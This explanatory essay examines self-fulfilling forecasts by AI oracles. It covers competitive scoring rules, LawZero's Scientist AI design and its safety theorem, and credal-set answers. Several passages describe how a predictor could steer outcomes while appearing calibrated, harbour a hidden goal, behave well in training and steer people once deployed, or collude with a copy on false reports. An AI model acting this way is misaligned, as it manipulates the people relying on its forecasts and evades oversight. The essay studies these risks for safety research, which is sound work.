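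Erasures make the counterfactual reading more likely, but they do not guarantee that the model ignores its real influence. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their friends in the real one. Similarly, a model could forecast a world where nobody reads its answers, but distort the forecast to affect which questions people ask it next. A model would be safer if it did not know that people read its answers, but developers would have to find and remove that knowledge, or keep every hint of it out of the training data.

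Rubi and Johannes see some reason for optimism. Reporting an estimated probability takes fewer steps than working out which report would score best, and both methods do equally well in training, so a model may learn the simpler one. Nobody has shown that large models do this, and the essay's overall view is that an oracle that ignores all its effects is unlikely to arise by default.

### Asking what follows from each response

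People can also change the question in a different way and keep reading the answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or below leaves it at 90%. A predictor that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70%, the highest number that does not trigger the extra care, and more patients would die.

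The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and then choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the correct forecasts then don't depend on what the predictor announces, if the announcement can affect the outcome only through the action and the action and outcome have no hidden common cause. Here the correct forecasts are 20% with extra care and 90% without it.

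A predictor may still score better by giving a false forecast, because the unit can check only the forecast for the action it takes. Deaths are harder to predict with the extra care than without it, so an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16 with care and 0.09 without. The predictor can get the lower error by reporting a 90% risk without care and, say, a false 95% risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, the 90% forecast proves accurate, and nobody tests the 95% forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule this out when there is a single predictor and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

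### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to put the same questions to two or more predictors and pay each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the squared error, the first one's expected payment is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken and q is the true probability. The variance q(1 − q) has cancelled out. Steering the unit towards a more predictable action would help both predictors equally, so neither gains anything on the other.

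Suppose both predictors report the false 95%. The unit withholds the care, and each predictor scores zero. If one switches to the true 20% and the unit acts on the more favourable forecast for each action, the patients get the care. The honest predictor then gains 0.56 (the square of 0.95 − 0.20) and the other loses the same amount. Both reporting 95% is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

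Hudson's theorem says that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor reports the true probabilities for that action. It assumes that:

- at least two predictors compete, and all of them know the true probabilities for every action;
- the predictors care only about their payments and reach an equilibrium;
- the decision-maker has consistent preferences and judges each action only by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it.

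The last assumption can be relaxed. With two predictors, the decision-maker can instead average the forecasts, provided the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected-utility theory. Picking a predictor at random and following its advice also works. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike achieves this result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

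A large number of possible actions need not be a great obstacle. A decision-maker can find the best of 1,024 actions in ten rounds by repeatedly asking the predictors to compare one half of the remaining options with the other half. If a predictor first names the action that the decision-maker will choose, one comparison between that action and all the rest is enough.

Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable. A predictor has no incentive to lie about them, but it also isn't penalized for small errors. Only a large error is risky, since a rival could exploit it by making the action look so attractive that the decision-maker chooses it. Decision-makers who want accurate forecasts for several actions can choose among them at random. They need to include only actions they would be willing to take, whereas an earlier method for a single predictor required giving every action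 some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones.

### Tests in a small artificial world

Hudson tested the rule in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose actions that looked good according to the forecasts. Hudson let the training signal pass through this choice so that ordinary training would reward models for influencing the decision-maker.

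The models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision-maker. They became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained to compete grew more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. It made little difference whether a model competed against an exact copy of itself or a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

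In a second experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition between slightly different versions of a model reduced steering faster and further than blocking the training signal that rewarded it. Competition between exact copies did about as well as blocking the signal. The main results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors, or first trained the models on historical data.

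This is good evidence that the incentive works as proved in a world built to match most of the theorem's assumptions. It provides little evidence about large models with different information. The theorem also does not cover predictors with a preference about the outcome itself. If two copies of a model both favored the unit withholding care, both could report 95%, and each would score zero, just as if both had reported honestly.

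### The influence that remains

Competition removes the reward for steering a choice, but a forecast can still affect the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A prediction that they won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, which makes the prediction come true. Describing the options in more detail reduces this influence, but any detail left out gives the forecast another way to affect the outcome.

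A forecast can also affect the outcome without going through the decision. A patient who hears a grim forecast may lose hope, whichever treatment the unit chooses. The founder could ask what her chances are if a certain fund invests, but her staff and other investors would still react to the number, so the conditional question might again have several self-consistent answers. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast is no longer guaranteed when it can affect the outcome in these other ways.

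Competition doesn't solve the problem with the founder's original question either. Suppose two predictors both honestly announce 0.9 and her investors react to the average. If one of them switches to 0.5, the average falls to 0.7 and her chance of success to about 0.67. The predictor that switched is now wrong by about 0.17 and its rival by about 0.23, so the predictor that reported falsely wins. The payments cancel the benefit of steering when each action has a fixed probability of success, but here the probability depends on the forecasts.

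Boeken and colleagues have another remedy that does apply to her question. They would give the same forecast to a group of similar cases, compare it with the share that succeed, and subtract an estimate of the error due to chance. The expected penalty is then (p − g(p))², with no reward for predictability. Telling founders that they are certain to succeed has an expected penalty of 0.0025 and telling them 0.9 has an expected penalty of zero, which reverses the ranking under the ordinary squared error. But the expected penalty is also zero for 0.1 and 0.8, so the score gives an oracle no reason to prefer any one of the three honest answers.

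## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what comes true?

If forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all earn the same score, something else in the predictor must determine which one it gives the founder. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's team conceded that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies. A system that had picked up a goal during training could choose the prophecy that served that goal, and its forecasts would still come true.

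Bengio and colleagues aim to train a system that has no goals. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it, and the team described the design in detail a year later. They call the predictor at its centre "disinterested", meaning that training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

### What the Predictor learns from

The Scientist AI has two main parts, the Predictor and the Scaffold. Given a statement y and context x, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is true. The Scaffold is explicit code around the Predictor that controls what people see.

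Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data. Measurements, program outputs and proofs enter as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, for example that a trade magazine predicted in 2025 that the startup would fail. Whether the magazine was right is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. An ordinary language model learns to continue stories about scheming AI, and the experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that text about AI can affect how a model chooses. For the Predictor, the same stories would only be evidence about what people write. (Bengio's team have specified what the sorting must achieve but have not yet given an algorithm for it.)

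The training target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions, and conditions on a fixed dataset D:

P(y | x) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D).

The training loss is zero only if Q matches this posterior on every question. The formula does not include anything that happens after someone reads the Predictor's answers.

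Bengio and colleagues add two rules to keep the Predictor from acquiring a stake in what comes true. The first requires it to treat released answers as interventions. It learns to answer questions such as "how likely is success if someone sets the released answer to 0.9?", but no training signal may flow back to it from the predicted effects. The second forbids training that rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor for the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This would rule out what the company did when it tried two oracles on live founders and kept the one with the better record.

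LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a predictor's incentive to make its own forecasts come true to that of a footballer who plays for Brazil, forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. A training signal based only on matches already played never rewards throwing a game to fulfil a forecast.

The effects of released answers can still enter the data later, as ordinary records for a new training run. The Predictor would learn something different from these outcomes than the founder's oracle did, whose answer fell from 0.40 towards 0.1 in the retraining loop. If the system announced 0.40 to a thousand founders and 308 succeeded, the result would be one point on the reaction function. The new Predictor should then answer 0.31 when asked what follows an announcement of 0.40, but it need not change its estimate for founders who hear nothing. It can only learn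 this if it can separate the effect of the announcement from that of a bad year for startups, which is hard if every founder heard the same number. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small cases where predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### One posterior, several answers to release

The posterior is a ratio of two numbers that the prior and the data determine, so it has exactly one value unless the question is conditional on something to which the system already assigns zero probability.

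This doesn't conflict with the founder's three self-consistent answers. A Predictor that understood her investors perfectly would put her chance at 0.40 if the Scaffold released nothing, 0.31 if it released 0.4 and 0.90 if it released 0.9. These are answers to different questions, and each question has one correct answer. The ambiguity returns only when the Scaffold has to print a single number. Bengio and colleagues require that number to satisfy a consistency condition:

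q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

The released number q must equal the Predictor's estimate after the Predictor accounts for the effect of releasing q. This is the equation g(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate of g in place of the true g. If several numbers satisfy it, the Scaffold picks one by explicit, audited criteria. If none does, the Scaffold can release a number that comes as close as possible to satisfying it.

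The closest-number rule can have a large effect on what happens, even when two forecasts are almost equally accurate. On the bridge where drivers change route at 0.5, announcing 0.5 produces a 0.1 chance of a jam, so the forecast is off by 0.4. Announcing 0.499 produces a 0.9 chance, so the forecast is off by 0.401. The rule picks 0.5 by a margin of 0.001, which happens to give the city mostly clear roads. With slightly different numbers, it would have picked the forecast that causes a jam nearly every day.

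The design moves the choice from a neural network, where nobody can see it, into code that people can read. This is an improvement, provided the Predictor hasn't made the choice before the Scaffold does.

### Which number does the analysed system release?

The 2026 paper is inconsistent about how q is chosen. Its definition of the harm from releasing an answer treats q as a number that the Scaffold has chosen to satisfy the consistency condition, at least approximately. But in the guarded system that its safety theorem covers, q is defined as Q(y | x), the Predictor's answer to the plain question. LawZero also describes this second procedure, in which the Scaffold asks the Predictor for q and then checks whether releasing q would be harmful.

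For a question about rain, the two procedures give the same number. For the founder they can differ, because her chance depends on what the Scaffold announces, and the plain question leaves that out. The posterior then averages over whatever the Predictor expects the Scaffold to announce. Her reaction function gives these results:

| What the Predictor expects the Scaffold to announce | Plain prediction | Her chance after its release |
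|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Either 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the top three rows, the released number is wrong. In the bottom two it is right, but the Predictor's expectation has already determined the founder's future, and the Scaffold's audited criteria are never used. Bengio and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that if the prior is certain that the system will release a particular fixed point, the posterior agrees with the prior. They ask for a broad, neutral prior, but this does not settle what a Predictor should expect from its own Scaffold.

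The Scaffold could probably close this gap by querying the Predictor about many possible announcements, solving the consistency condition and sending the chosen solution through the safety check. The proof of the safety theorem would still work, since it applies to any set of Predictors labeled dangerous. But the set of dangerous Predictors would change, so the arguments that it is small would need to be rechecked.

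The repair also requires a very accurate Predictor. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the founder's curve never rises more than half a percentage point above the diagonal. A Predictor that underestimated her chances by half a point throughout would find no optimistic answer, only the self-consistent one at about 0.09.

### Shuffling the future

Besides a rule about code that bans certain training signals, Bengio and colleagues want to express disinterest as a mathematical property, which they call consequence-invariance. Relabelling the possible futures should not affect a system with no preference about the future, as long as the relabelling changes neither the past nor any prior probability. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin.

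Write σ for such a relabelling. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every allowed σ. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, so that a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as the step from σQ to σQ′.

The Bayesian posterior has this property because its formula contains only prior probabilities and past data, and σ changes neither. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also has it, so an invariant Predictor need not be accurate. A reward for making heads come up lacks the property. It would score one of two equally accurate Predictors higher if that Predictor's answers led to more heads, and swapping heads with tails would reverse the ranking.

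Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, the system announces a probability q that the marker will go right. The true probability then equals q if q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two limits. Every number from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent at every position. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, which would make the true probability 1 − q, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

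A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker to +10. It would announce a 3/4 chance of a step to the right whenever the marker is to the left of +10, 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and 1/2 when it is at +10. The marker would reach +10 after about 20 steps on average, and would then spend about 93% of its time within two steps of it. Three-quarters of the steps with a forecast of 3/4 would go right, so auditors who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

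Consequence-invariance rules this out. One allowed relabelling reverses left and right, both in the random noise and in the released forecasts. If q(z) is the forecast at position z, an invariant predictor must satisfy

q(z) = 1 − q(−z).

At 0 an invariant predictor must forecast 1/2, but the steering predictor announces 3/4. An invariant predictor's forecasts at −5 and +5 must add up to 1, but the steering predictor announces 3/4 at both. An invariant predictor may still pull a marker on the right towards +10, but then it must pull a marker on the left equally hard towards −10, and chance determines which target the marker ends up near.

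One of the example's two acknowledged limits is that symmetry does not prevent steering toward a target on the axis of symmetry. A predictor that announces 3/4 everywhere to the left of 0 and 1/4 everywhere to the right satisfies the equation and keeps the marker near 0. This matters for the old worry about AI that makes the world more predictable, because a marker that stays near 0 is much easier to forecast than one on an unbiased walk, which would typically be about 100 steps from its starting point after 10,000 steps. Training on a fixed dataset does not reward this kind of steering, however.

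The number of suitable relabellings also limits the protection. On a circle with a random starting point, for instance, any position can be relabelled as any other, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any of them. Few real questions are this symmetric, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection remains in realistic cases.

The founder's question has no such symmetry. Announcing 0.4 gives her a 0.31 chance of success. If success and failure were interchangeable, announcing 0.6 would give her a 0.69 chance, but it gives her only 0.54. Swapping success with failure is therefore not an allowed relabelling, so symmetry cannot rule out a bias towards 0.1 or 0.9. The ban on training signals that depend on consequences has to protect her instead. How the ban relates to the formal symmetry is an open question, though the team argue that any objective that rewards preferred futures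 violates both.

### The safety theorem

A training process with no preferences could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem bounds the probability that this happens.

The designers name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They put the Predictor behind a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it is predicted to raise the risk of H too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. This definition uses the ideal posterior's probabilities, since nobody knows the true ones.

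Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, and define two quantities:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

If νₜ(A) is the probability that the Predictor is in the dangerous set A after t steps of training, the theorem is

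νₜ(A) ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the dangerous fraction within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The conclusion therefore depends on C and R being small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

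The paper stresses that the theorem does not assume independence, but without independence the tiny estimate is much less convincing. A neural network that underrates one style of manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes because of a single flaw. The fraction of Predictors that are dangerous might then be closer to 1% than to 10 to the power −20,000. The paper's appendix notes a similar exception, that dangerous Predictors stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

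The argument about C is that training contains no signal about harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to. This is a fair reason to expect C to be modest, but it doesn't provide a number. C is also a strange quantity to estimate, because it compares trained Predictors with randomly initialised ones of equal accuracy, and a random network almost never reaches a trained one's accuracy.

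Self-fulfilling predictions expose a different weakness, because the argument about coordinated mistakes concerns Predictors that depart from the honest posterior. A forecast that starts a bank run can be honest and accurate, and a single such forecast is enough to cause harm. If that forecast would get through the guardrail even with the ideal posterior as the Predictor, it would also get through with nearly all highly accurate Predictors. R would then be close to 1, and the theorem would give no useful bound.

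For this case, Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the ideal posterior is safe enough behind its guardrail over the whole period of use. They point out that checking each answer separately does not guarantee this, because many small, acceptable risks can add up. For the founder and the bank, the safety argument depends mostly on this assumption and on how the Scaffold chooses, and little on the theorem.

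A simpler result in the appendix needs neither C nor R. As training brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, the system's risk approaches that of the guarded posterior. This result avoids guesswork about rare Predictors, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computation. Neither result covers misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or several Predictors that influence one another. The last omission matters here because two counterfactual oracles that react to each other can recreate the fixed points that each was built to avoid.

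### Could a goal hide inside the Predictor?

Training could produce a predictor with a goal even if it never rewards one. A large network might develop an internal process that pursues its own aim and predicts well in the meantime.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answered this question partly with an argument from simplicity. A theory of the world that includes a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, and the prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. This argument works against an agenda added to a finished theory. It is weaker against a goal in the weights of the network that approximates the posterior, because those weights are not among the theories the prior ranks. The paper also proposed that the AI keep no memory between questions, so that any long-term plan would have to start over with each question.

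The 2026 reply addresses the network itself. It argues that a hidden goal can cause serious harm only if it shows up in the system's explanations or makes the Predictor depart from the posterior in a coordinated way, and that the training loss penalises such departures.

In the random walk, if the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely, the posterior's plain forecast is 1/2 at every position. The predictor that steers towards +10 gives 3/4 or 1/4 at almost every position, so comparing its forecasts with the posterior's immediately reveals the steering, which the outcomes never would. But nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic question. In practice, training can only penalise a Predictor for contradicting the data or its own other estimates, and the scarcest data will be about the effects of its own future answers.

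A related objection is that the network may contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. For example, a Predictor might represent internally that announcing 0.1 will drive investors away, yet output a low risk when the Scaffold queries it about harm. AI safety researchers call the task of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

Bengio and colleagues respond with a component called the Explainer, which generates relevant statements in plain language, such as "the investors will read this forecast" and "most of them follow the oracle". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system computes its final answer from these probabilities. If an explanation did not support the answer, its probabilities would be inconsistent and the loss would rise. The team accept that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may contain information that it cannot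 express in words. The Explainer should help in the founder's case, because investors' reactions are easy to describe.

### Checking from the outside

Someone who can only question the Predictor will struggle to confirm that its training was disinterested. To catch a violation of the symmetry, they would have to find a relabelling of the future that preserves all prior probabilities and moves the events they care about. Bengio and colleagues agree that consequence-invariant training is hard to certify from behaviour, and would rather build the property into the training objective. One part of the objective would fit the Predictor's beliefs about the past to the data, and another would fit its forecasts to those beliefs, with a stop-gradient so that fitting the forecasts could not change the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction satisfies the formal symmetry.

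The team suggests testing the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by sampling many Predictors with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would hardly confirm it. Finding none in a thousand would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. Supporting a rate of one in a billion in the same way would take about three billion Predictors. An outside auditor would therefore learn more from the training code, the data records and the rule for choosing between versions than from the Predictor's answers.

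### What LawZero has tested so far

No one has published a test of a trained Predictor on questions like the founder's. As of late November 2026, the research listed on LawZero's website consists of papers on the design and one set of experiments with existing language models. In those experiments, the researchers disturbed a model's internal activations while it processed one sentence in a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique used in training that switches off parts of a network.

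The researchers therefore discuss whether a model could recognise from such traces that it is in training. A Predictor that could do this might match the posterior during training and steer people afterwards, which counts as a rare accident in the safety argument. The experiments show that ordinary language models can detect the disturbances, but not that any model uses them this way.

In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

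A useful first experiment would need a much smaller budget. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers could fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and contextualized data to compare the two approaches. The fine-tuned model could then make forecasts for a small artificial market with a known reaction function. Researchers could test whether it learns the whole curve, and whether its plain answers lean towards 0.1 or 0.9 before any Scaffold has made a choice.

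## Can a fixed rule replace the choice between answers?

In the Scientist AI, the Scaffold, which is the code around the Predictor, chooses between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues list criteria it may use, such as how closely an answer satisfies the consistency condition, how well calibrated it is on past data, or how low its predicted risk of harm is. The founder's three answers all satisfy the condition exactly, and calibration on data from before the oracle existed cannot distinguish them. That leaves criteria about outcomes, and using one means preferring some futures for the founder over others.

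Heitzig proposes that an oracle report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and that a rule laid down in advance determine this set completely. This is meant to avoid choosing one correct answer out of several, because a system could learn to exploit whatever procedure makes that choice. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people and wants to keep that influence, which counterfactual questions remove.

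### Why a correct range is not enough

To apply this to the founder, we need to know how her investors react to a range. Heitzig assumes that they respond to its midpoint m, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls her chance towards the baseline of 0.4. If w is the width of the range, her chance after the oracle announces the set C is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.24w.

This is a weighted average of g(m) and 0.4, with a weight of 0.6w on 0.4. A single number has zero width, so the formula gives g(p) as before. If the set has gaps, m and w are calculated from its lowest and highest members. If the oracle announces nothing, f gives 0.4.

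| Announced | Midpoint | Width | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.41 |

An obvious requirement is for the resulting chance to lie within the announced range. Every row of the table meets this requirement, including "0 to 1", which can never be wrong. An oracle that only had to meet it could tell the founder "30 to 50%" or "70 to 95%" and be right either way, so it would have as much power over her future as before. Asking for the smallest correct set doesn't help, because 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each a correct set with one member, and none contains another.

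Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition, strong self-consistency:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Checking it means listing every announcement the oracle could make using only numbers from C, including no announcement, and working out the chance that follows from each. These chances must include every number in C and no others.

The three single answers now fail. With the set {0.9}, the oracle could announce 0.9, which leads to 0.9, or announce nothing, which leads to 0.4, a value outside the set. The range from 0.7 to 0.95 also fails because it excludes 0.4. Every strongly self-consistent set must contain the baseline.

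### The smallest self-consistent set

At least one set meets this condition, and one such set is the smallest. Both facts follow from the Knaster-Tarski theorem, here in a more general form than the one for reaction functions that never fall. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. By the theorem, any order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself has fixed points, one of which is below all the others.

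The sets of probabilities form such a lattice when we order them by inclusion. The greatest lower bound of a group of sets is their intersection, and the least upper bound is their union. F(C) is the set of all chances that can follow from announcing some part of C. If C is contained in D, every part of C is also a part of D, so F(C) is contained in F(D). F therefore preserves the order however people react, even if their reactions jump or reverse direction. The founder's g had to be continuous or increasing to guarantee a correct single number, but F needs no such assumption.

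The smallest fixed point is the intersection of all sets closed under reactions. Call a set C closed under reactions if F(C) is contained in C, as is true of the whole range from 0 to 1. Let M be the intersection of all such sets. Since M lies inside each closed set C, F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. This holds for every closed set, so F(M) is contained in M. Applying F again shows that F(M) is also closed under reactions, so M is contained in F(M). The two sets are therefore equal, which makes M strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is closed under reactions and so contains M.

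If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, every announcement leads to the same chance, and M contains only that number. An oracle asked about rain, for example, would still answer "30%". If M is the whole range from 0 to 1, no narrower set is strongly self-consistent, so the answer is vague because of the question, not the method.

### Starting from no answer

A computer can build the smallest set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly, each time adding whatever chances the current set makes possible.

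The procedure takes only a few steps for the bridge, where no single forecast was correct. Drivers there cause jams with probability 0.9 if they hear a number below 0.5 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Suppose that they respond to the midpoint of a set, and that without a forecast the chance of a jam is 0.9. The first step gives {0.9}. Announcing 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.1, so the second step gives {0.1, 0.9}. From this set, the service could announce nothing or 0.1 alone, which both lead to 0.9. It could also announce 0.9 alone or both numbers, whose midpoint is 0.5, and either choice leads to 0.1. None of these options adds a new number, so the final set is {0.1, 0.9}. If the service announces this set, the actual chance of a jam is 0.1.

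Logicians had already used fixed points in a similar way for sentences about their own probability, such as "this sentence has a probability below one half". In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) uses a fixed-point construction to give such sentences a meaning, though some receive only a range of probabilities. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* applies the idea to rational belief, where a person's degree of confidence can undermine itself if it must be a single number.

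For the founder, the first step gives 0.4, and the second adds 0.31, the result of announcing 0.4. The third adds 0.23, from announcing 0.31 alone, and 0.27, from announcing 0.4 and 0.31 together. Later steps add many more numbers, which approach 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore works with sets that include their own limits. The procedure then leads to the smallest such set, provided that small changes to an announced set change the outcome only slightly.

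Heitzig ran this calculation on a grid of probabilities. The resulting set contains every grid point from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few scattered points above that, up to 0.40. It includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the search starts from a baseline below the watershed. If the oracle announced this set, the founder's chance would be about 0.22, since her investors respond only to the set's lowest and highest values.

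Heitzig also offers an even-handed version. The search starts from the set of the baseline and all the self-consistent single answers, here {0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9}, and enlarges it. All four numbers stay in the set, because 0.4 follows from announcing nothing and each of the others follows from announcing itself. The result is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains all four, which for the founder is the full range from 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing this range gives her a chance of about 0.41, close to the 0.4 she would have had without an oracle.

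### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A scatter of separate points is hard to report, so Heitzig also restricts the answers to intervals. The answer then has a simple description if two conditions hold:

- The reaction to a single number, g, is continuous and never falls as the number rises.
- Reactions do not overshoot, meaning that a range never leads to a chance outside those that its individual members would produce.

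Under these conditions, the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from the baseline. For the founder, the search goes through the same numbers as the oracle retrained from 0.40, but the steps are only calculated and nobody acts on them. The founder hears "between 10 and 40%".

(Her investors do overshoot for ranges close to certainty. Any single number from 0.98 to 1 would give her a chance of about 0.945 to 0.95, but announcing that whole range gives 0.941. This violates the second condition, though her interval is still 0.1 to 0.4, because the search never gets near such ranges.)

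Heitzig rejects the rule of stopping at the stable answer nearest the baseline, though it may seem more natural. To see why, suppose the founder's baseline were 0.6 instead, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. Announcing 0.6 alone would give her a chance of 0.54, which falls outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, so that interval would not be self-consistent. Further corrections would lead down to 0.1.

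For a yes-or-no question, the search is easy to finish. If the oracle rounds both ends of the interval outwards to two decimal places, the interval can grow only about a hundred times before it fills the whole range. Questions that need several numbers use convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members, and Heitzig approximates these with a finite family of many-sided shapes. The search is still guaranteed to finish, but for three numbers and an accuracy of 0.03, the bound on the number of steps exceeds 100 trillion. A search may stop far sooner, but each step must consider every part of the current set.

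### Neutral about outcomes, but tied to the baseline

The rule treats success and failure symmetrically, so swapping the two labels throughout the problem would swap them in the answer. It also gives the same set every time, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

However, it favours whatever would have happened without the oracle. The founder's smallest set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because her baseline is 0.4, although announcing 0.9 would have been honest and much better for her. Near the watershed at 0.8, a small difference in the baseline can more than double her chance. With the same reactions, she would hear "10 to 79%" and have a 0.37 chance if her baseline were 0.79, but hear "81 to 90%" and have a 0.83 chance if it were 0.81. If the true baseline were 0.79 and the developers estimated it from 1,000 founders who received no forecast, they would put it above 0.8 about one time in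 five.

The oracle could also follow a simpler fixed rule, such as always announcing the single answer that repeated correction reaches from the baseline. This would remove the choice equally well, and the founder would hear 0.1. The set has two advantages over this rule. It exists even when no single number is correct, as in the bridge example, and it leaves the founder with a 0.22 chance instead of 0.1, at least if her investors treat ranges as the formula assumes.

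### How people respond to a range

The formula for her investors is invented, and research on real audiences supports only parts of it, including that width matters. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, surveyed about 10,000 households in six euro-area countries in September 2020. They told randomly chosen groups the average professional forecast of economic growth, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, or both, and told a control group nothing. Comparing the groups, they estimated that one percentage point more uncertainty about growth lowered a household's monthly spending by over 3%. The effect was about as large four months later, though statistically less certain. Expectations of average growth had little effect.

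This suggests that uncertainty can push people towards caution rather than a neutral value. If the width of a range pulled the founder's chance towards 0.1 instead of 0.4, announcing "10 to 90%" would give her a chance of about 0.26, not 0.41. But an announced range doesn't always make people less certain. Coibion and colleagues found that many households had been even less sure about growth than the forecasters were. On average, households that heard about the forecasters' disagreement became more certain and spent more, although those that had been very sure became less sure. An oracle would therefore need information about how uncertain its audience already was.

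The assumption that people respond to the midpoint of a range is also doubtful. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports several studies in which people given a range tended to focus on one end of it. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes an experiment on cancer risk from drinking water in which about half of the participants took the highest figure to be correct, even though the message named a lower figure as the most likely. Some evidence does show a pull towards the middle, but it concerns verbal descriptions of probability. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports that laypeople in 24 countries read phrases used by the climate panel IPCC, such as "very likely", as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

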